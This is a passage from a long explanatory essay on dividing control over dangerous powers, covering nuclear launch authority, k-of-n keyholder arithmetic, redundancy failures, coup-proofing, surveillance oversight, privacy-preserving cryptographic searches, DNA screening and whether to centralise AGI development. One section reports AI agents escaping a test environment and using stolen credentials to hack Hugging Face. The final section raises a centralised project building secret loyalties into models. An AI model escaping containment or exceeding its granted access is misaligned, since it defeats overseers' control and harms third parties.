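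In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to be a missile officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force discharged him. Higher-ranking officers have said they would refuse an illegal order, but an order can be disastrous without being clearly illegal. In 1974 the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, reportedly told commanders to check with him before carrying out a nuclear order from Richard Nixon, who was drinking heavily in the months before he resigned. This may have been prudent, but Schlesinger had no legal right to make a launch depend on his approval.

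Relying on one person also creates a risk that nobody can give the order to launch nuclear weapons. Bill Clinton reportedly lost the card with his nuclear codes for months. After a gunman shot Ronald Reagan in 1981, hospital staff threw away the clothes that contained his card, and the FBI later recovered it from a bin.

The main argument for sole authority is speed. James Winnefeld, a retired admiral, wrote for the Carnegie Endowment (2019) that the president would have to understand a nuclear crisis and direct the response under "extraordinarily intense time pressure". If missiles are already on their way, the president may have only minutes to decide, and waiting for a second person could remove the chance to respond.

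The argument is weaker if the United States is considering using nuclear weapons first. In that case, some scholars would require the defence secretary to confirm that the order is genuine and the attorney general to confirm that it is legal. Some members of Congress would require a declaration of war. Opponents reply that allies might doubt American protection, and that a president might need to strike an enemy who was about to attack. Another difficulty is that the president appoints and can dismiss both officials. The vice president, whom the president cannot dismiss, would be a more independent second keyholder. In a 2023 poll, 61 per cent of Americans said they were somewhat or very uncomfortable with sole authority.

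### How many keyholders should have to agree?

Under k-of-n control, raising k makes abuse less likely but paralysis more likely. Suppose, for example, that each of five keyholders has a 5 per cent chance of being corrupt and a 10 per cent chance of being unavailable, independently of the others. Abuse is possible if at least k of the five are corrupt, and the authority is paralysed if fewer than k are available.

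The general formula for the risk of abuse, where p is the chance that any one keyholder is corrupt, is

P(abuse) = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to i = n.

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i people from n. The chance that exactly three keyholders are corrupt is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or about 0.113 per cent. Adding the much smaller chances for four and five gives a total of about 0.12 per cent, which is the chance that corrupt keyholders hold enough keys if three are needed.

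| Keys required | Risk of abuse | Risk of paralysis | Risk of abuse with a 1% chance that all five are corrupted together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 0.001% | 23.4% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.05% | 3.2% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 8.1% | 1.003% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 41% | 1.00003% |

With a single keyholder, the risks would be 5 per cent for abuse and 10 per cent for paralysis. Requiring three of five keys greatly reduces both. Requiring a fourth key cuts the risk of abuse by a further 0.11 percentage points but adds about 7.3 points to the risk of paralysis, so it is worthwhile only if abuse would be at least 65 times as bad as paralysis. That may be true of launching a nuclear weapon but is unlikely for tapping a phone in a kidnapping case.

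The last column accounts for a common-cause failure, one event that defeats several safeguards at once. For instance, all five keyholders might owe their jobs to the same person or rely on the same false report. The risk of abuse then cannot fall below 1 per cent, however many keys are needed. Once the rule requires three keys, the authority would gain more by making the keyholders independent of one another than by adding a fourth key.

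The arithmetic works only for actions that need several people. If each of the five has a full copy of a secret, any one of them can leak it, so the risk of a leak is 22.6 per cent, compared with 5 per cent if only one person has it. Requiring three people to approve each official use would not help, because anyone with a full copy can leak it without approval. K-of-n control can protect a secret only if nobody has a complete copy, which cryptographic key-splitting makes possible for some kinds of secret.

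### When extra safeguards backfire

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan warned that adding guards at American nuclear sites after the September 2001 attacks could make the sites less secure. One reason is common-cause failure. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes his comparison with aircraft engines, in which 40 per cent of engine failures also destroy all the other engines, for instance by starting a fire. If each engine has an unrealistically high 10 per cent chance of failing on a flight, and the aircraft can fly on one, the chance of a crash is 10 per cent with one engine, 8.2 per cent with two and 11.5 per cent with three. Boeing used this kind of analysis when it chose two engines for its 777.

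Separate backups can also share a weakness that nobody planned. *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) gives the example of the DC-10 airliner, which had three hydraulic systems to move its control surfaces. In 1989 the tail engine of one DC-10 broke apart, and the debris disabled all three systems.

People can also create a common-cause failure on purpose. A bank in Northern Ireland had a vault that opened only if two managers worked together. In 2004, as Bunn and Sagan recount, thieves kidnapped the families of two managers, who then helped them take £26 million. Insiders can also conspire with each other, as they did in about 10 per cent of the crimes in a database that Bunn and Sagan cite. An authority can make such conspiracies harder to arrange by choosing the second keyholder at random and at short notice.

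Sagan's other two reasons concern behaviour. Guards, unlike engines, may leave the work to others because they know they have colleagues. If colleagues sign 80 per cent of requests without reading them, a corrupt employee who needs one signature will get it at least 80 per cent of the time, even if every colleague is honest. People may also take more risks because they trust the safeguard. On the night before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, managers who had favoured a delay changed their minds after an official reminded them that a critical joint had a second rubber seal, but the cold weakened both seals.

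Matthew Bunn, Sagan's later co-author, accepted the warning but disputed the size of the effect in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004). In one of Sagan's models, a lone guard is 75 per cent effective, and each extra guard lowers everybody's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn thought it more plausible that each extra guard would multiply everybody's effectiveness by a constant, such as 0.85 or 0.95. The choice makes a large difference to how well the whole group performs:

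| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99.5% |

No public data showed which column was closest to reality, and Bunn suggested collecting evidence from mock attacks on nuclear sites. Bunn also pointed out that many sites employ large guard forces, which would make little sense if six guards protected a site no better than none. A larger force can also divide control in ways that a small one cannot. Russian nuclear weapons guards, for example, work under a three-person rule, which requires enough staff to put three people on every sensitive task. A later computer simulation in Ghaffarzadegan (2008), *How a System Backfires*, supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, but because it was built on those hypotheses,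 it cannot show how strong the effects are at a real site.

Sagan's argument is therefore more useful as a list of things to check than as a reason to employ fewer guards or keyholders. The most important check for keyholders is whether they examine the evidence separately, because five people who read the same summary and sign one after another may provide little more protection than one.

### Rival security forces

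Rulers have long divided control of armed force between rival organisations, and there is better evidence about how well this works. A ruler who fears the army may create a presidential guard, secret police force or militia outside the army's chain of command, a practice called counterbalancing. In *Preventing Coups d'état*, De Bruin (2018) tested this practice using 16 case studies and data on security forces in many countries. Coups were less likely to succeed where rival forces existed, but rival forces did not reduce the number of attempts, and creating a new force made an attempt more likely in the following year.

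Rival forces might defeat coups by making it harder for plotters to coordinate, or by giving some armed men a reason to resist. De Bruin found more support for the second explanation. Members of a presidential guard have a reason to resist a coup because new rulers would probably disband the guard. But army officers may resent a new force that takes their money and status, and stage a coup before it becomes strong.

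The overall effect depends on how these changes combine. Suppose a country has a 4 per cent chance of a coup attempt each year and half of attempts succeed, so the annual risk of a successful coup is 2 per cent. If a new force halves the success rate but doubles the chance of an attempt in its first year, the risk that year is still 2 per cent. If the chance of an attempt later returns to 4 per cent, the risk falls to 1 per cent.

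The kind of force may matter too. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État* describes De Bruin's later book, which links new militias and intelligence services to more coup attempts the following year but finds no significant link for presidential guards or militarised police. The book also finds that a coup is more likely to turn into a civil war if a rival force is armed. For example, plotters took power in the Dominican Republic without bloodshed in 1963, but a coup there two years later led to civil war.

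De Bruin could not rule out that rulers create new forces because they already expect a coup, in which case the new force might not cause the attempt. A coup researcher who reviewed the book for PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, was unimpressed by counterbalancing as a way of preventing coups, which fits De Bruin's finding about attempts. De Bruin's results still suggest that, for other central authorities, a second body protects better if its members would lose something by going along with an abuse, and that the period when it is taking power from the first body is dangerous.

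### Secrecy against oversight

Overseers cannot restrain an authority without knowing what it is doing, but each person who knows might leak it. Adding overseers raises this risk less when many people already know. At the earlier made-up leak rate of one person in a thousand each year, adding 50 overseers to a secret shared by 1,000 staff raises the annual chance of a leak from 63 to 65 per cent. If only ten people share the secret, the same 50 overseers raise the chance from 1 per cent to nearly 6 per cent. Fear of leaks is therefore a weak reason to exclude overseers from a large surveillance programme. It is a better reason to limit how many of them see a closely held secret such as a weapon design, though one or two could still inspect it.

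The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court is a compromise that lets judges review secret surveillance requests without disclosing them to the public. In most cases only the government's lawyers appear before it. From 1979 to 2012 the court rejected only about a dozen of nearly 34,000 applications. In 2013 its presiding judge said that this count left out applications that judges had forced the government to change, which made up nearly a quarter of the total over one three-month period.

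The court's decisions depend on the quality of the information it receives. In 2016 and 2017 four different judges approved surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's election campaign. All four relied on the FBI's account, and nobody appeared for Page to dispute it. The Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, later found 17 significant errors and omissions in the FBI's applications. His staff then sampled 29 other applications. Four had no file of supporting evidence, and the staff found apparent errors in all of the other 25. The Justice Department later said that only two of the errors it had confirmed in the 29 applications were important.

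Horowitz could find the errors because his staff could read the FBI's files. An inspector general works inside a government body, so the body does not have to show its secrets to outsiders. The inspector also reports to Congress. But the president can dismiss most inspectors general. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 in one night without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law required. That September a federal judge ruled that he had broken the law, but did not reinstate them. Although the inspectors worked in separate departments, the same president could dismiss them all, so adding more inspectors would not remove this common cause of failure.

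Whistleblowers can tell overseers where to look. American intelligence staff with an urgent concern about secret work can take it to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to Congress. In August 2019 an intelligence officer complained that Trump had asked Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden, a political rival. The inspector general found the complaint credible, but the acting intelligence director did not send it on, because Justice Department lawyers advised that the law did not require him to. Congress learned of the complaint only because the inspector general disclosed its existence, and received the complaint itself after a public row. Trump dismissed the inspector general in April 2020.

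Official channels are of little use when the officials who receive reports of abuse already know about it and accept it. Several attorneys general had heard hints about the FBI's COINTELPRO programme but did not ask about it. The public learned of it after March 1971, when activists burgled an FBI office in Pennsylvania and mailed the files to newspapers. Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about the NSA led to reforms, including outside lawyers in some surveillance court cases. But Snowden took far more documents than those reforms required, and other governments could learn from what the newspapers published. Security that would have stopped Snowden and the burglars would also have kept the public from learning about these programmes.

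### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Companies face the same conflict when outsiders examine their AI systems. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a large group of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen login details to hack into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

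In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but did not say what the three had disclosed.

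The researchers disagreed in public posts and in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, without giving further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. The letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes that OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. They fear that the company's statements about the dismissals will discourage other staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

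Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can break a rule by sharing something to help an evaluator, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who cause it trouble. To judge the accounts, an outsider would need to know what the three shared, what the policy said and how OpenAI had treated other staff who did the same. OpenAI has not published this, and doing so might reveal the information it wanted to protect. OpenAI also wrote the policy, investigated the suspected breach and chose the penalty. METR is not well placed to judge the dispute, since it took part in some of the conversations and depends on companies for access.

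Whistleblower law may not help much when an AI company does something dangerous but legal, because most such laws protect only people who report lawbreaking. California now protects some AI safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company. This protection does not cover reports to an outside evaluator such as METR, even if the company invited it in.

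A company could reduce the problem by agreeing with its evaluators in advance on what staff may tell them, and by letting an outsider confidentially review any dismissal over such conversations. The review would give one more person access to the secrets, but OpenAI had already shared some with METR. Without such a review, even a justified dismissal can discourage oversight, because colleagues who don't know the reasons have to guess what they can safely tell an evaluator.

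## Limiting what the centre can see and take

Judges, inspectors and second keyholders protect people only while they do their jobs, and a president or chief executive can often replace them. Engineers can sometimes make abuse harder, whoever is in office, by building a system so that the central authority never holds the data or cannot read it. The simplest approach is data minimisation, which means collecting and keeping only the data a task needs. A corrupt director, a bribed clerk, a foreign hacker or a court with a lawful order cannot then take data that the authority did not collect or keep.

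### Messages a company cannot read

With end-to-end encryption, the sender's phone scrambles a message so that only the recipient's phone can unscramble it. The company that carries the message sees only the scrambled version. The messaging app Signal works this way and also avoids keeping readable copies of its users' contacts, groups and call logs.

Signal's *Government Requests* lists eight legal demands that it has made public since 2016. In the earliest, a federal grand jury in Virginia sought information about two users. Signal could supply only the date and time a user registered and the date they last connected. Prosecutors seem to have learned from such replies. In March, Signal (2026) disclosed that a grand jury in Washington had asked only when the accounts for 37 phone numbers were created and last connected. Seven of the numbers had no account, Signal had nothing from the relevant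 period on 24 others, and it handed over the times for the remaining six. A court had ordered Signal to keep the subpoena secret for a year, but relaxed the order after the American Civil Liberties Union took up the case. Another subpoena from the same court became public in November 2026.

Even these short replies reveal that a number has a Signal account and roughly when its owner last used it. In a country where the police treat use of the app as suspicious, that could be enough to get someone arrested.

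Encryption in transit also doesn't protect copies left on the phone. 404 Media's *FBI Extracts Suspect’s Deleted Signal Messages Saved in iPhone Notification Database* describes how the FBI recovered incoming messages from a defendant's iPhone after Signal had been removed, because the phone had saved the text of its notifications. Apple has since fixed the flaw, as Schneier noted in *FBI Extracts Deleted Signal Messages from iPhone Notification Database* (2026). Even before the fix, the FBI needed the phone itself to read the messages. An agency that has to seize phones one at a time cannot quietly read everybody's messages, as it could if a company stored them all in readable form.

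### Google's location histories

The police could run geofence searches because Google kept users' location histories on its own servers. In December 2023 Google announced that it would store the histories on users' phones instead. Users can still back them up online, but the backups are end-to-end encrypted, according to 9to5Google's *Google will store Location History, Maps Timeline on your device for privacy*. Google (2026) told the Supreme Court in a brief in the Chatrie case that by July 2025 it had moved or deleted all the histories on its servers, so it could no longer answer geofence warrants that relied on them.

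Before the change, users depended on Google's lawyers to challenge warrants. From 2022 the company objected to more than 3,000 geofence warrants as unconstitutional, and in over 2,500 of those cases the police never replied, which suggests that many police forces had asked for more than they were prepared to defend. Google successfully challenged one warrant that covered more than a thousand people attending funeral services at an Islamic centre in New Mexico, and another that covered large parts of San Francisco for a total of two and a half days. But new managers could have stopped objecting. Once the data is stored on users' phones, the company has nothing to search, even if its managers want to cooperate.

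Google still has other data. Bloomberg Law's *Google’s Location Data Move Will Reshape Geofence Warrant Use* (2023) points out that Google's terms allow it to collect locations from searches and other apps even when Location History is off. EPIC's *Google’s Location Data Policy Update* warns about reverse keyword warrants, which police use to find out who searched for a particular phrase. Many other companies also collect location data. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) gives the example of Starbucks, whose privacy notice allows it to collect customers' precise locations and sets no specific limit on how long it keeps them.

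The change can also hinder criminal investigations. If Google had made it before 2019, the police could not have found Okello Chatrie through Google's servers after the credit union robbery. They might have tried phone company records, but those are less precise.

### Finding a suspect among encrypted records

Some companies must hold sensitive records. A phone company, for instance, needs to know who called whom in order to send bills. Cryptography can still limit what someone learns by searching such records. Garfinkel compares this to a police dog that sniffs a bag for explosives. If the dog is accurate, the officer learns whether the bag contains explosives and nothing else about its contents.

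The case of the High Country Bandits, who robbed a series of American banks, showed the need to limit what investigators can see. The FBI obtained records of about 150,000 phones that had been near three of the banks during the robberies, and found one phone that had been near all three. This led to the robbers, but the FBI had also collected the numbers of nearly 150,000 other people, and no established procedure controlled what it did with them. *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* (Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford, 2016) describes a way to find the one phone while keeping the other numbers encrypted. Several agencies have to take part, each with its own secret key. It suggests three agencies, corresponding to the three branches of government.

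The method relies on a kind of encryption that gives the same result in whatever order people apply their keys. Here is a toy version with small numbers. To encrypt a phone number, an agency raises it to a secret power and keeps the remainder after dividing by 23. Let the phone number be 2. Agency A, whose secret is 3, gets 2³ = 8. Agency B, whose secret is 7, turns the 8 into 8⁷, which leaves a remainder of 12. If B had gone first, it would have got 13, which A would then have turned into 13³, and that also leaves 12. Each phone therefore ends up with one fixed code, although neither agency knows the other's secret. (Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, so that nobody can work backwards.)

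The full search has four steps:

1. The agencies take the phone records from a store where every number is encrypted with all of their keys. This encryption includes random values, so the same phone looks different each time it appears and nobody can match the entries.
2. Each agency in turn removes its own layer of the random encryption and adds a layer of the fixed kind. The other agencies' layers keep the numbers hidden throughout.
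3. The agencies compare the resulting codes and pick out those that appear in every set.
4. If there are far more matches than expected, any agency can stop the search by deleting its temporary key. Otherwise, they decrypt the matches and nothing else.

With 150,000 records, this took 10.5 minutes on three test servers, compared with almost two hours for an earlier version.

A matching phone can still belong to an innocent person. Suppose the records for each bank contain 50,000 phones, drawn at random from a region with ten million. On average, 1.25 phones would appear in all three sets by chance, and with only two banks, the figure would be 250. A courier who regularly visits banks is more likely to match than a random phone owner. Detectives still have to investigate the people who match, although the protocol hides everyone else.

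### Tracing contacts without reading the call records

The same researchers apply the idea to contact chaining, in which investigators look for a suspect's associates by following phone calls. If everyone calls 30 people, a search that goes three calls out from one suspect takes in about 27,000 people. The search can take in far more if the suspect has called a popular pizza restaurant.

In the protocol, a warrant therefore states the suspect's number, how many calls away from the suspect the search may go, and a maximum number of contacts. The search does not continue through any phone with more contacts than that, except the suspect's. The agencies send the suspect's number to its phone company, which ignores the request unless every agency has signed it. The company returns each contact's number, encrypted so that only that contact's phone company can read it. The agencies pass these encrypted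 numbers on to those companies, which reply in the same way until the search reaches its limit. Each company also sends the agencies a copy of every number it looks up, encrypted with all the agencies' keys. The agencies can then compare these numbers with other sets, such as the numbers of phones near a crime, and decrypt only the matches.

| Party | Holds | Learns |
|---|---|---|
| Phone company | Its own customers' call records | The warrant, and which of its customers' numbers went to the agencies |
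| One agency | The warrant and its own key | How many phones are within range, how many calls each is from the suspect and which company serves it |
| All the agencies together | All the keys | The few numbers that appear in every set they compare |

A second version hides which company serves each phone. That matters when a company is so small or local that its name alone might make a number look suspicious.

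In tests with three agencies and four phone companies, a search that returned 27,338 encrypted numbers took under two minutes. Encryption added a good deal of computing. At the average rate Segal and colleagues measured, a search returning 150,000 numbers would take the companies' servers about two and a half hours of processor time in total, while a version without encryption never needed more than ten seconds. But because the servers shared the work, the encrypted search of that size finished in about ten minutes, which is short for a criminal investigation.

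The data came from a Slovakian social network with 1.6 million users, so the tests do not show how the protocol would perform on a national phone system. It is still a prototype, and no agency is known to use it. It also assumes that everyone follows the steps, that no phone company secretly helps an agency, and that the agencies do not all conspire. The last assumption might not hold for three agencies that answer to the same president. If it does hold, the protocol guards against theft as well as abuse, because a hacker who copied the stored records would need every agency's key to read them.

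### Screening DNA orders

Private searching is more advanced in biology. Laboratories order custom DNA from companies called synthesis providers, some of which check each order against a list of dangerous sequences. Both the order and the list may be sensitive, because an order can reveal a valuable trade secret and the list could help someone who wants to cause harm.

SecureDNA, which a non-profit foundation launched in late 2022, compares a provider's DNA orders with a database of dangerous sequences without showing either side the other's data. The database stores the sequences only as codes computed with a secret key. The provider must turn each piece of an order into the same kind of code without learning the key or revealing the order.

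The toy arithmetic from the phone search works here too. Let a piece of the order be the number 2 and the secret key be 7, so the correct code is 2⁷, which leaves a remainder of 13. The provider picks a random number, say 3, and sends 2³ = 8 to computers called keyservers. They raise the 8 to the power of 7 and send back 12. The provider cancels the 3 by raising 12 to the power of 15, which leaves 13. This works because 3 × 15 is 45, one more than a multiple of 22. The provider sends the 13 to the database, which reports whether the code is on the list. The keyservers receive only the disguised 8 and never reveal the 7 to the provider.

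No keyserver has the whole key either. Suppose that three keyservers hold the numbers 11, 15 and 19. These lie on a straight line, and one step back from 11 is 7, the key. Any two of the numbers are enough to fix the line, but one alone reveals nothing about the key. To use the key, the first two keyservers raise the 8 to the powers of 11 and 15 respectively. The provider squares the first answer and divides it by the second, which gives 8⁷, because 2 × 11 − 15 = 7. The keyservers have applied the key without ever assembling it. This is k-of-n control over a calculation, so a spy who recruits someone at one keyserver gains little.

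The split gives less protection against the foundation. Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, call the foundation the "singular root of trust" because it generates the key, issues the certificates the rest of the system relies on and distributes the software. They also found weaknesses in how parts of the system authenticate one another, the main one of which was fixed in version 1.1.0. They judged that the secrecy of customers' orders was solidly protected.

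SecureDNA's developers have reported screening 67 million base pairs, or letters, of DNA made by providers in the United States, Europe and China. The system is free and returns results almost at once. It can flag a match as short as 30 base pairs, whereas one commercial tool listed by Johns Hopkins University's Center for Health Security starts at 50. An optional feature in the new version gives the provider a signed record proving that it screened an order.

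The main weakness is outside the software, because customers can go to a provider that does not screen. Sherman and colleagues knew of no law that required screening. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) found in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that screening had become central to biosecurity policy in places including the United States and the European Union, but that many providers, particularly in poorer countries, had no explicit duty to screen. Screening also does little to stop trusted insiders. Researchers with a good reason to order a dangerous sequence can get an exemption from a biosafety officer, and someone in Bruce Ivins's position, developing vaccines at an army laboratory, might well have qualified for one.

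### Proving that secret warrants followed the rules

Zero-knowledge proofs can help show the public that investigators are obeying the law, which hiding data from investigators does not do. A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the information that makes it true. Garfinkel describes 2016 work by the computer scientist Joshua Kroll, who showed that an organisation can often prove it is still following an approved procedure without publishing the procedure's details.

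Suppose the law requires every surveillance warrant to have a judge's signature and to name no more than 20 phone numbers. For each warrant, the agency publishes a commitment, a string of characters that reveals nothing about the warrant but will no longer match if the agency changes the warrant. The agency then publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the committed warrant carries a valid signature and names at most 20 numbers. Anyone can check the proof, and the suspects learn nothing from it. If phone companies refused to act on a warrant that had no published commitment, the agency would also find it hard to use warrants that it had kept out of this system.

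Such a proof covers only rules that a computer can check. The applications to monitor Carter Page would have passed this test despite their errors, because a judge approved each one. The method would be a useful addition to an inspector who reads the files, but a poor replacement for one. It is still a research idea for surveillance warrants, but Garfinkel believed in 2018 that the Estonian government had used a related technique, private search, to find mismatches between companies' tax records without collecting the records.

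### Nielsen's "provably beneficial surveillance"

Each of these systems answers one narrow question, whereas Bostrom wanted surveillance that could stop any individual from causing a catastrophe. Nielsen asks whether such a system could leave people at least as free as they are today. He would call it "provably beneficial" if it came with mathematical proofs where possible and very strong practical safeguards elsewhere. He offers the idea as a counterpart to proposals for provably safe AI, which he thinks would work only if well-meaning people built the most advanced AI systems.

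Nielsen takes some hope from recent history. Apple knows far more about him, he writes, than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about the typical citizen. Yet Apple, Google, Microsoft and the NSA seem to have done relatively little harm to individuals, given how much they know. He accepts that abuses happen and does not recommend any of these organisations as a model. In 2000, he would not have been surprised to hear that the abuses by 2023 would be orders of magnitude worse than they were. He asks why they were not worse, and leaves the question open.

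The Stasi's files did more harm than Apple's data has, probably in part because the Stasi served a one-party state, which could jail people or end their careers without worrying about independent courts or a free press. Apple cannot arrest anyone, and its customers can leave. If that is the reason, the harm depends on who holds the data and what restrains them, and Apple's data could quickly become dangerous if a government seized it. Some of the harm may also be hidden, as COINTELPRO's was for years. The record so far is therefore weak evidence that large stores of data are safe, and a better argument for building in technical limits while the people in charge are still willing to accept them.

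Nielsen also observes that most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight, have rarely divided the work among people with different motives, and have often faced no effective competition. He finds this encouraging because it means designers have hardly tried some obvious improvements. Segal and colleagues' protocol is an example of dividing the work, and Nielsen mentions Signal as a case where the people in charge really try to put users first.

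He leaves most of the design to later work. "Beneficial" would include civil liberties, many kinds of privacy and the freedom to develop most science and technology, but he does not define it further. He also does not say what the system would watch, who would run it or how anyone would establish the guarantees.

A private search can only look for something specified in advance, such as a phone that was near three banks or the DNA of a known pathogen. Bostrom's black ball is a technology that nobody has discovered yet, so nobody can specify it, and this gap looks especially hard to fill. Software could instead watch everything people do and alert a human only when something looked dangerous, much as Garfinkel suggests using software as a screen between data and officials. But in a world of eight billion people, if the software wrongly flagged one person in 100,000 each day, officials would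 be looking into the lives of 80,000 innocent people a day.

### Who writes the list and who builds the system

Hiding a search list also hides any abuse of it. SecureDNA relies on a curator to choose the sequences, and outsiders cannot inspect every entry. For DNA this may not matter much, because a legitimate customer whose harmless order is refused will complain. It matters more when the people being searched never find out. In 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would compare photos with a hidden list of known child-abuse images before uploading them. Critics objected that a government could demand that Apple add other pictures, such as protest posters. Apple replied that it would refuse and would use only entries supplied by child-safety organisations in at least two countries. It dropped the plan the following year. Requiring two independent sources is a sensible safeguard, but it protects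 the list only while the company can resist pressure to change the rule.

Segal and colleagues argue more broadly that any process touching the private data of people who are not suspects should be public and unclassified, even if the details of each investigation stay secret. The public would then know what kinds of list exist and who can add to them, though not every entry.

A government can also order a company to redesign its product, as Britain did with Apple's encrypted backups. Encryption cannot protect users from a company that has agreed to remove it, which is a serious limit. Data minimisation still makes such an order less useful, because a company that starts collecting messages today cannot hand over last year's. Customers may also notice the change, as Apple's did, even if the order is secret.

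Users also have to trust whoever makes their phones and software. A messaging company could release an update that copies each message before encrypting it, and a flaw in the phone can expose messages that the app encrypts correctly. Publishing the source code helps because outsiders can then look for such problems. Sherman and colleagues worked largely from SecureDNA's published code, but they could not see the software that monitors the system for misuse, so anyone relying on that software has to trust what the foundation says about it.

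### Threats that encryption hides

The most serious objection is that these designs protect dangerous people too. If a group plans an attack on Signal, no company can search the group's messages, and a court order will produce little more than the dates when an account was created and last connected. Investigators who already have a suspect can seize a phone, recruit an informer or watch the person. They are worse off when they have no suspect, which is when searches of everyone's data are most useful.

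How much this matters depends on whether an attack needs anything besides information. Someone who wants to build a nuclear weapon needs plutonium or enriched uranium, and someone who wants to make a virus from its genetic sequence needs the DNA. Authorities can check sales of these materials without reading anyone's messages, so DNA screening can protect both the public and customers' privacy. Checking sales helps less against a secret that can be copied, such as a stolen AI model. One person can send the model to another in an encrypted file, and the authorities would then have to look for the computers that run it.

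## One authority or several

An authority has to keep some things, such as a model's weights or a stock of plutonium, so data minimisation cannot protect them. A government can keep them in one place or divide them among several bodies. Whether centralising reduces the total risk depends on what outsiders could take from each body and whether the other bodies could resist one that abused its power.

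### One store or five

Suppose that five stores each have a 5 per cent chance of a breach in a given year, independently of one another. If each holds the same copyable secret, the chance that at least one breach exposes it that year is 22.6 per cent, as with the five keyholders who each had a full copy. A single store is safer than the five together if its own risk is below 22.6 per cent, even if it is four times as risky as any one of them.

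Personal records are different, because a thief who breaks into one store gets only the records in it. If each of the five holds a fifth of the records, the expected loss is 5 × 5% × 1/5, or 5 per cent of the records a year. One store holding everything has a lower expected loss only if its annual risk is below 5 per cent. At 5 per cent, the average loss is the same, but the single store loses everything about once in 20 years, while five independent stores would all fail in the same year about once in three million years. The difference matters if a complete set is worth more than its parts. Using the stolen OPM files to spot CIA officers, for instance, works well only if the files are nearly complete.

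Now suppose that attackers can choose their target. Each of the five stores faces one serious attack a year, with a 5 per cent chance of success. A single store with a better security team would cut that chance to 2 per cent, but it would attract more attacks because it is a more valuable target.

| Attacks a year on the single store | Chance of a breach | Better than five stores for a copyable secret? | Better than five stores for divided records? |
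|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 4.0% | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 9.6% | Yes | No |
| 12 | 21.5% | Yes | No |
| 20 | 33.2% | No | No |

If the same five attackers all attack the single store, it is still the better place for a secret but a worse one for records. The five stores may also share a weakness, such as the same software. If they always failed together, the chance of losing a copied secret would be 5 per cent instead of 22.6 per cent, and a single store would be safer for the secret only if its own risk were below 5 per cent. The expected loss of records would not change, but the thief would get all of them at once.

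When the power to act is divided among several bodies, the others can resist one that abuses its share. Suppose each body's leader has a 5 per cent chance of abusing power. With five bodies, the chance that at least one leader does so is again 22.6 per cent, but that leader has only a fifth of the power and faces four rivals. As with the keyholders, the chance that three or more do so is only about 0.12 per cent. Dividing power therefore makes small abuses more common and overwhelming ones much rarer. This is worthwhile if the worst abuse would be permanent, provided the five leaders do not all answer to the same person.

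### The debate over a single AI project

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar consider whether to centralise the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can. A government would either merge the existing projects or close all but the leading one. By "Western" they mostly mean American.

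Davidson and Hadshar expect a single project's weights to be harder to steal in some respects, because it would have fewer security systems to get right, more money to spend on them and closer help from the government. But China would also have a stronger motive to steal the weights, and might start trying before the defences were ready. The project could also have more employees than all the projects it replaced combined. In their example, a government replaces three companies of 100 employees each with one project of 1,000. If all the employees could copy the weights, and one person in a thousand leaked them each year (a made-up rate), the yearly chance of at least one leak would rise from 26 to 63 per cent. Davidson and Hadshar do not know whether centralising would make theft less likely overall, but they think it is more likely to keep the weights from weaker thieves than from China.

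The effect on racing is also uncertain. Companies in a race may neglect safety, and a merger would end the race between American companies. Regulation might achieve much of the same benefit, though, and rivals have some reason to check each other's systems and to look more responsible. Pooling computer chips could increase the American lead over China, which would leave more time to pause before building something dangerous. But China might centralise too, and the merged project might be slow and bureaucratic. Stopping the project would also be politically hard for leaders who had justified it as a way to beat China.

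The main worry about a single AI project is concentrated power. If the project built a secret loyalty into its models, few outsiders would have both the skill and the motive to expose it. It could also stop selling its best systems without losing customers to rivals, as a competing company would, and this would leave everyone else weaker by comparison. It would work more closely with the White House than any one of several companies could, because the president would not have to divide attention among them. The government could require the project to sell access widely and accept outside checks, but it could also drop these rules later.

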